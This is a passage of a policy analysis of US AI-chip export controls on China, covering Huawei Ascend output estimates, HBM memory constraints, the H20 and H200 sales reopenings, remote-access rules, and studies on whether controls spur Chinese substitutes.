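People closer to production describe tighter supply. Richard Yu of Huawei said China's advanced capacity could not meet demand for phone chips and AI chips at the same time, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%* gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon, another AI chipmaker, 11%, with about 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for the same production lines. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 accelerators that year,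 Tom's Hardware reported.

If Huawei gets about 26,000 wafers a month and still runs short, its yields are probably well below 35%, or its phones take most of the wafers, or SMIC has less capacity than SemiAnalysis forecast. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so the worked example is more reliable as evidence that memory limits Huawei's best chips than as an estimate of how much SMIC could produce if memory were plentiful.

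Production is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend chip made by SMIC takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes.

Packaging is a smaller problem for now, because Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of experience with it and can still import many of the tools. But a failed package wastes two good dies and scarce memory. If Huawei's packaging yield rose from 80% to 90%, the same supply of Chinese HBM would be enough for 270,000 chips instead of 240,000. Packaging will probably become a bigger problem, since Huawei plans to get most of its performance gains through 2028 by fitting more or larger dies into each package.

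### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Date | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 at most | None | None | Official assessment, no public method |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone | None | Model of wafers, dies and memory |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs | None | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
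| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | High end of public estimates, with assumed growth |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | Twice the median case |
| Trump administration, as reported | December 2025 | None | "A few million" 910Cs | None | No public method |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | No unit figure | Model of each source of memory |
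| IDC | October 2026 | Over 300,000 in the first half | 572,000 in the first half | None | Count of shipments |

Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, gave the lowest figure, 200,000 Huawei AI chips a year, at a congressional hearing on June 12, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. As a forecast of how many chips Chinese customers would get, his figure was much too low. The market research firm IDC later counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2025 alone. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reported that Kessler was talking about "production capacity", so he may have left out chips with TSMC dies. Excluding them would have been a reasonable way to measure what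 China could make alone, but nothing in his reported testimony shows that he did so.

By contrast, 800,000 now looks about right for 2025. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, published by Tom's Hardware in August 2026, cites market data putting Huawei's shipments at 812,000. McGuire had called 800,000 double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published 805,000 three months earlier. He attributed a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, which is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026 if only Chinese memory is used.

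Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was also too low, mainly because they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Ten days after their report, Huawei announced the 950PR, which uses such memory, and it later planned to make 750,000 of them in 2026. Their forecast of HBM supply has held up well. They expected enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs, although the 950DT uses less memory.

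Some of the disagreement comes from counting dies rather than finished chips. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs account for 1.2 million of that total, and treating 1.6 million as the number of finished chips would greatly overstate the plan.

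The Trump administration's reported estimate is the hardest to defend. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the decision to allow H200 sales had reportedly taken into account a forecast of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. He asked for the analysis behind the decision and pointed out that China would now have to make the 910C without TSMC. Huawei shipped only 572,000 accelerators of all kinds in the first half, according to IDC figures reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

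That count also makes Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million look slightly high, though still possible. To reach it, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. If it shipped the same number in the second half as in the first, its total for the year would be about 1.14 million.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. A B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so this is roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100 equivalents, below Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. McGuire's two cases work out to about 650,000 and 1.3 million H100 equivalents for 2026, and 1 million and 2 million for 2027. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI is more pessimistic about later years, putting its output at just under a million even in 2028.

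### Nvidia's output and China's demand

All of these numbers are small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, about four times Huawei's total, and the average Nvidia chip to have nearly seven times as much computing power. Huawei would account for less than 4% of the two companies' combined computing power, or about 6% at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei. This comparison probably overstates Huawei's position, because Nvidia's software gets more performance out of its chips.

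Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM has only about 0.5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output, but 1.4% of its memory bandwidth. These chips suit inference fairly well, but there are too few of them to meet demand.

China's own demand is a fairer comparison for a claim about supply, although it is harder to measure. Chinese customers took about four million accelerators in 2025, according to the data in Tom's Hardware, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and about 1.6 million from Chinese companies. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese accelerators grew that fast, they would reach about three million, about a million fewer than Chinese customers took in 2025.

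Market reports also suggest a shortage. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, wrote in August that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In October, according to Huxiu, Huawei rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company was still far from meeting domestic demand and urged its suppliers to produce more. Quoted prices for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because HBM had become more expensive, so the increase is better evidence of a memory shortage than of strong demand for the chip.

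Market share doesn't measure this shortage. TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers and internet companies' own chips would take 79% of China's AI server market in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). If the United States kept Nvidia out, Chinese companies could supply every accelerator sold in China and still leave most customers waiting.

Unit counts have a similar weakness. IDC reported that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in the first half of 2026 but did not say which chips they were. They had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or 678,000 if they were all H200s. Huawei's 572,000 chips had the computing power of between 290,000 and 450,000 H100s, so Huawei may have supplied either more or less computing power than Nvidia.

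ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the supply of chips to estimate the country's total stock at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A separate analysis for ChinaTalk, based on what Chinese AI models need, reached almost the same number. This agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because the second analysis found a minimum need of about 558,000 and then assumed that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time. At 40%, the result would be 1.4 million. If the 2.8 million estimate is right, Huawei's output in 2026 adds nearly a third to China's stock in one year.

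### How much is sufficient?

The quantity that matters under Part 768 is how many accelerators China's armed forces need. There is no reliable public figure for this, but a large data centre gives a sense of scale. According to McGuire, the biggest AI data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100 equivalents. Since the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, Huawei's chips could, on paper, fill almost two such data centres.

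That would probably be plenty for armed forces that mainly want to run finished models on their own data. Whether they could also train a leading model would depend on the 950PR. Without it, the chips with Chinese HBM would fill less than half of one Colossus. The government would also have to put the armed forces ahead of commercial customers. It could probably do that, since it was already rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Moolenaar cited.

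So a company could reasonably argue that China already has sufficient quantity for its military. BIS's best reply would be to cite military-civil fusion, which would let it count the chips of companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba as part of the military need. That is reasonable up to a point, but if BIS applied it to every Chinese company, military need would equal national demand, and the separate definition in Part 768 would have no purpose.

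Supporters of the chip controls usually have a broader aim. McGuire describes the goal as maximising America's AI advantage by making it hard for China to develop or run AI at scale. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, cited both aims, saying that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation and hurt the American effort to win the AI competition (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). If the aim is to keep China's total computing power far below America's, Huawei's output is far too small to make the control ineffective.

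The gap between the two standards could widen. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output in 2026. It would be hard to argue that an army needs more, but this would be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If the standard is keeping up with Nvidia, China could increase production enormously and still never reach sufficient quantity.

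ECRA's quantity test does not mention the military, so under it BIS could judge a control on total computing power against that control's actual goal. China might pass the Part 768 test on the production figures for 2026, but it would clearly fail ECRA's.

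## What buyers and governments did when Nvidia sales to China reopened

In the summer of 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume selling AI chips to China, and in January 2026 it approved a much better chip. Both times the Chinese government held purchases back, although many Chinese companies wanted the chips. Customers never got to choose freely between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, which would have been the ideal test of whether Huawei's accelerators are accepted substitutes. The two reopenings still give some idea of what customers would have chosen.

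### The H20 in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay just under the American limits. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August, it agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

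The Chinese government responded within weeks. On July 31 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another chip Nvidia had made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips.

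Nvidia had thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. It sold about $50 million. Colette Kress, then its finance chief, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Only the competition would be evidence of foreign availability, and Nvidia did not estimate how much of the shortfall was due to competition.

### The H200 in 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. In January the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and could send China no more than half as many as they sold to American customers. The chips were made in Taiwan and incurred a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's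 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Hardly any chips reached China at first. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the number of licensed buyers was growing, so a lack of American licences did not cause the delay.

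ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of H200 chips in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

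Far more chips, about 600,000 H200s, were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. They said the chips were there because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, despite demand from technology companies (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if these chips were there legally, they had already passed the American controls and only the Chinese government was keeping them from the mainland.

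On November 17 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. So many chips were already waiting in Hong Kong that sending more would have made little sense, but Nvidia may have had other reasons.

Kress also said that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. That is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Given Kessler's testimony, Nvidia is unlikely to have sold the rest before July. Nvidia may not have counted chips awaiting delivery as sold, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile.

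If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei was expected to make in 2026, so Beijing was turning away a lot of computing power during a shortage. This shows how much the government wanted to avoid depending on American chips, but it is poor evidence that Chinese customers considered Huawei's chips good enough.

### How each side used foreign availability

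Huang argued for years that Huawei would take whatever business Nvidia had to give up. In June 2025 he told CNBC that if American companies stayed out of China, Huawei would have China and everyone else "covered". In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

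David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was at least as worried about Huawei's sales in other countries as in China. When a Malaysian official announced a project using Huawei chips in May 2025, Sacks wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". That July he defended the return of Nvidia's H20 to China, arguing that its sales would keep Huawei from having the home market to itself and using it to grow and then compete abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that the remark offended Chinese officials and contributed to their campaign against the H20.

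Huang's and Lutnick's arguments are in tension. If Huawei can easily replace Nvidia, access to American chips will not be enough to keep Chinese developers dependent on them. If the developers would stay dependent, Huawei's chips are not yet very good substitutes, and withholding Nvidia's does some harm to Chinese AI companies. A consistent version of the case is that Huawei's chips were worse in 2025 but would improve quickly if Chinese customers had nothing else to buy.

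Supporters of controls replied that Huawei's chips were inferior and scarce. McGuire's December 2025 analysis was subtitled "Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia and U.S. Export Controls Should Remain". In July, twenty former officials and other security experts had written to Lutnick that the H20 was a powerful chip for running AI models and that he was wrong to treat it as outdated. Some politicians opposed sales regardless of what Huawei could supply. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

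Much of this disagreement is about whether an American chip sold to China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. Suppose Huawei can make 100 chips and customers want 300. If Nvidia sells them 150, Huawei still sells all 100, and China ends up with 250 chips instead of 100. But if Huawei could have made 300, it might lose up to 150 orders to Nvidia, with no increase in China's total.

In 2026 China was much closer to the first case, since Huawei could not keep up with demand. The Straits Times reported in September that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply. A company that cannot fill its orders loses few of them to a competitor, so the critics were probably right about the immediate effect of selling H200s. Sacks's argument was about Huawei's growth over several years, and the 2026 shortage is not enough evidence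 to confirm or refute it.

### What market shares can and cannot show

According to Huang, Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. By all accounts its share has since fallen a long way, but estimates of the drop differ. ABC News reported Bernstein's estimates, Deng reported TrendForce's, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reported IDC's.

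| Source | Market | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | AI chips | Nvidia about 40%, Huawei about the same | Nvidia 8%, Huawei 50% (forecast) |
| TrendForce | AI servers | All foreign suppliers 34% | All foreign suppliers 21% (forecast) |
| IDC | Data-centre accelerators | Not given | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% (first half) |

Bernstein and TrendForce had published their forecasts by June 2026, when almost no H200s had arrived in China. IDC still counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of the year, but Kessler's testimony suggests that few were licensed H200s. Huawei therefore probably supplied more computing power than Nvidia in those months, unless IDC's count included many smuggled chips, which would tend to be more powerful.

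At the end of September, Eric Xu of Huawei said that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. In a press release relayed in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), the company acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. IDC put Huawei 106,000 chips behind Nvidia for the first half of the year, so if Xu meant units, his claim was probably wrong for that period. Huawei could have moved ahead over the summer, or Xu might have been counting revenue or leaving out smuggled chips.

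Even a reliable market-share figure would be hard to interpret. For example, customers might want 100 chips and, if free to choose, buy 70 from Nvidia and 30 from Huawei, which can make only 40. If either Washington blocks Nvidia's sales or Beijing blocks the imports, Huawei's share rises to 100% and customers are left 60 chips short. Huawei's share would also reach 100% if its chips became so good and plentiful that nobody wanted Nvidia's, but only in that case would the share be evidence of foreign availability.

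In 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales to China, so its falling share there is weak evidence of what customers preferred. Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, was right that Nvidia had "definitely lost significant ground to Huawei", but that could have happened because customers were not allowed to buy from Nvidia.

The kinds of chips customers installed are a little more informative. In the first half of 2026, they bought 1.016 million accelerators other than graphics processors (GPUs), the type Nvidia makes, according to IDC figures in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That was slightly over half the market, and Chinese companies made most of them. Many customers must therefore have at least started moving their software away from Nvidia's. Even if they did so reluctantly,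 they will find Chinese chips easier to use next time.

Prices can show demand that market shares do not. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a Chinese university's procurement result from October 21 that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, a little over $60,000. By late October, a mainland quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times as high as a year earlier. If customers regarded Huawei's chips as full substitutes, they would have switched long before the price tripled. The evidence is thin, since it is one small purchase and a quote that may not have led to a sale. Huawei's prices were also rising, so switching would not have been cheap.

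### Renting and smuggling American chips

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and running its programs there over the internet. For years American controls did little to stop this, because they applied to shipping the chips and not to using them remotely. The House passed a bill to close the gap, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler, who called remote access "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

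One such provider is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

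There have been several other smuggling cases, although The Straits Times described the quantities of Nvidia's most advanced chips reaching China as modest. Buyers of smuggled chips take legal risks and do without Nvidia's support, which suggests that they consider these chips much better than what they can buy legally. But a few determined buyers may not be typical.

Neither kind of access counts as foreign availability under Part 768, which requires a non-US source. Both show demand for American chips. Renting is especially useful evidence because Beijing's import approvals do not apply in Malaysia, so a Chinese company renting there is freer to choose its chips. Even there, the comparison with Huawei isn't quite fair, because Huawei had kept most of its best chips for customers in China.

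The Commerce Department restricted renting with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said they wanted to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

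Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s, 333 B200s or 86 Rubins. The totals of linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them.

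BIS considers the applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting American chips to recommend products, but it can use them to train a large language model only if the data centre has a licence or stays below the threshold.

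Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies' own operations there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also makes it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to get foreign factories to make their advanced processors. This could reduce the supply of Chinese-designed accelerators too, since Huawei once obtained millions of dies from TSMC.

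The rule is good evidence that American officials thought Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips and were renting them in significant amounts. BIS would have had little reason to write it if those companies were content with Huawei's chips. But the rule is only indirect evidence of how much they actually rented.

Beijing's import policy suggests the same thing. Its terms for the H200 kept most of each company's allowance outside the mainland, so officials seem to have accepted that Chinese companies would use American chips. They apparently objected to building China's own data centres around a supplier that Washington could cut off. The new American rule may now make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips overseas, too.

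China's commerce ministry said the United States had "arbitrarily interfered in the normal trade" between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The protest is consistent with continued demand for rented American chips, but the ministry would probably have objected to the rule even if nobody in China were renting them.

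### Few Ascend chips abroad

By late 2026 there was little sign of the spread abroad that Huang and Sacks had warned about. The Malaysian project that alarmed Sacks was to use 3,000 Ascend chips, but Malaysia's government distanced itself from the announcement a day later. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported that Huawei was leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology and was exploring markets that included Malaysia and Egypt. But Huawei had postponed offering the 950 abroad, except through its planned cloud service.

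In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips, even outside the United States, might break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. Some foreign customers may have stayed away because of this warning rather than the quality of the chips. Huawei's weak exports are therefore no clearer a measure of quality than its strong sales at home. They do show that foreign customers had few Ascend chips to buy, which undercuts the claim that Huawei was ready to replace Nvidia around the world.

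Huawei may find it easier to win customers in Malaysia now that most companies there need a licence to get Nvidia's advanced chips. But while memory remains scarce, sending 950DT chips to Malaysia leaves fewer for customers in China.

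## Whether export controls create the substitutes

American export controls have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, and the study best designed to test the effect found that they also led Chinese companies to do more research. No study has yet measured whether controls bring a product as good as the American one to market sooner. The legal test in Part 768 covers only what buyers can get now, so an exporter cannot win a claim by predicting that a Chinese substitute will exist in three years, even if the control is the reason it will exist.

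### How a control could help a rival

Suppose a Chinese chip factory can choose between an American etching tool with a long record and a Chinese one that few factories have used. A bad tool can ruin a lot of wafers, so the factory buys the American one. The Chinese toolmaker then has no customer to tell it what goes wrong in daily use. If the US government blocks the American sale, the factory has to buy the Chinese tool and help fix it. The Chinese company gains money and experience, and the American company loses revenue that would have helped pay for its next model.

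An article in American Affairs, a political journal, argues that export controls did create substitutes, because without the controls Chinese chip factories would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. It predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will probably be able to run with half of its tools made in China, even without government support. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, focuses more on American companies. It warns that they are losing research money as Chinese factories replace American tools with Chinese, Japanese and European ones.

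Chinese toolmakers have grown. Three of them were among the world's 20 largest in 2025, up from one in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Piotech, which makes deposition equipment, had about 13 times as much revenue in 2025 as in 2020. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues* also quotes an analyst who saw signs of falling profit margins as Chinese companies undercut one another. China was building many new chip factories then, so its toolmakers would probably have grown a good deal without any controls.

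Foreign toolmakers also kept selling to China. China spent $38 billion with the five leading ones in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Most Chinese factories could still buy foreign tools for older chips, so the controls gave Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers mainly for advanced production, where their tools were weakest.

### China's plans came first

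China decided to replace foreign chipmaking tools long before the United States restricted them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the policy to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A more detailed plan in September 2015 set deadlines for particular machines, including domestic immersion lithography before 2025 and EUV before 2030. The Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main American controls.

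China has also come to dominate industries where it faced no American controls. It leads the world in solar cells and the equipment for making them, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai helped train the suppliers that now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. Open trade can create competitors too. The comparison has limits because, as CSIS acknowledges, solar equipment is much simpler than lithography equipment.

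Controls can also slow the development of substitutes. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts. Foreign toolmakers also helped Chinese factories install equipment and solve production problems, and some did research for them. New rules that month cut off much of this help. An industry analyst cited in Caixin Global's *Chinese chip firms play down impact of new US export curbs* (2024) expected the December 2024 restrictions mainly to slow research at Chinese equipment companies, because they would have to develop parts in China that they used to buy abroad.

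The research spending of eight listed Chinese toolmakers fits this account fairly well. It grew extremely fast after 2015, then its growth slowed somewhat after 2021, just as the controls became much stricter. But CSIS offers a second explanation, that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign tools and temporarily had less need for domestic ones, and does not think the data can settle the matter. Another CSIS report, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, is more definite, concluding that controls clearly accelerated an existing drive.

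The Chinese memory maker YMTC shows why the two accounts are hard to separate. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips. The next year YMTC began working to remove American technology from its supply chain, an effort that involved more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. YMTC was under no significant American controls at the time and was responding to what had happened to ZTE.

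### The comparison that would settle it

An ideal experiment would block American sales of only one of two kinds of tool that are equally hard to make and receive the same subsidies. If a guaranteed market matters most, the Chinese version of the blocked tool should begin improving faster soon after the control starts. If Chinese policy matters most, the Chinese versions of both tools should improve at about the same pace. Researchers could test the effect of losing components by checking whether, among Chinese makers of the blocked tool, those that had used the most American parts fell behind.

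Economists would need to measure each tool's speed, accuracy and breakdowns rather than its sales. Chinese factories have these figures but do not publish them, so economists have had to use patents, company accounts and trade records. YMTC's campaign suggests that these studies may also underestimate the effect of controls. If companies that are not yet restricted also start replacing American suppliers, comparing them with restricted companies will miss part of the effect.

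### American suppliers and their customers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues examined what happens to American suppliers when their Chinese customers become subject to controls. They collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations from three BIS lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. They used a commercial database of business relationships to find the American companies that sold to those organisations, and compared them with similar exporters whose Chinese customers were not on a list. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after.

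The American suppliers cut back much more than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often than the comparison group, and began 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They did not make up for this by finding more customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue fell 8.6% and their employment 6.6%.

Investors had expected some of this. In the 20 days after a listing, the shares of affected suppliers did 2.5% worse than expected from general market movements. That comes to $857 million in market value for the average company and about $130 billion for all 156. The total is investors' estimate of lost future profits, so it should not be added to the lost revenue. The companies did not significantly reduce their capital spending, which is some evidence against the idea that losing Chinese sales forces American companies to stop investing.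 Crosignani and colleagues did not report on research spending, which would be the better test.

Listed Chinese companies gained Chinese suppliers and lost American ones, while their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already sold to them also gained revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. These figures measure supplier relationships and sales, so a Chinese part that works half as well as the American one it replaced still counts as a complete replacement.

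Trade data show the shift to allied suppliers more clearly. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, tracks monthly exports of 32 kinds of chip-related product from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares products and destinations covered by American controls with those that were not. American exports of the controlled chips to China fell by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%.

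Most of this is ordinary foreign availability, since ASML and Tokyo Electron existed long before the controls. Some of it is also stockpiling. The largest increase followed the American rules of November 2023. By then Japan and the Netherlands had begun to require licences themselves, and Chinese buyers had good reason to expect more restrictions. The method also cannot fully separate the effect of the controls from that of a Chinese boom in building chip factories, which would have raised demand for equipment in particular.

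### Research and patents after controls

The study closest to the ideal experiment examines an older rule. In 2006 the United States proposed restricting exports to China of goods that could help China's military. The goods corresponded to 77 categories in trade statistics. After public comments, officials dropped 18 categories and restricted the other 59 from June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported only the dropped goods.

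| Change relative to the comparison companies | Size |
|---|---|
| Imports of the restricted goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of the restricted goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of those goods | +361% |

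This is good evidence that a control can increase research in the country it targets. The two groups of companies had similar trends before the rule, and the change began soon after it. Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, so the companies were not just filing worthless applications. The result for research spending is less secure than the patent results because it was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched each company with a close equivalent.

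The 361% increase is small in absolute terms, at 0.07 more patent applications per supplier a year from a base of about 0.02. The economists also had to identify the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some of these companies may have entered the business because of the control, and others that tried and failed would be missing from the sample.

When officials decided which items to stop controlling, they considered whether each was available from other countries, though they gave this less weight than military use and the volume of American exports. The goods that stayed restricted were therefore probably harder to replace than the others, which helps explain why imports from the rest of the world did not fill the gap. When allied suppliers can fill such a gap, as they did with chipmaking equipment, Chinese companies have less reason to develop their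 own substitutes. Getting allies to join a control makes it more effective at first but also increases the incentive to build a substitute.

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite for companies on the Entity List. They compared Chinese companies on the list with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Being listed reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14% when adjusted for citations by other patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and the others may have filed more patents.

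The two studies' findings can be reconciled. The 2007 rule took away products, which companies then tried to make themselves or do without. The Entity List also disrupted research partnerships, which are harder to replace. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents among Chinese companies whose technology the restricted fields relied on, similar to the suppliers' response to the 2007 rule. Cao and colleagues had only a few years of data after most of the listings, while Liu and colleagues followed companies for six years.

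Other work on the Entity List is closer to the 2007 result. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster, reports that listed companies and their Chinese suppliers produced more patents, while American suppliers produced fewer. Investors seem to have thought business would move from the American suppliers to the Chinese ones. After a listing, shares in the American suppliers did 2.93% worse than expected, and shares in the Chinese suppliers did 3.48% better.

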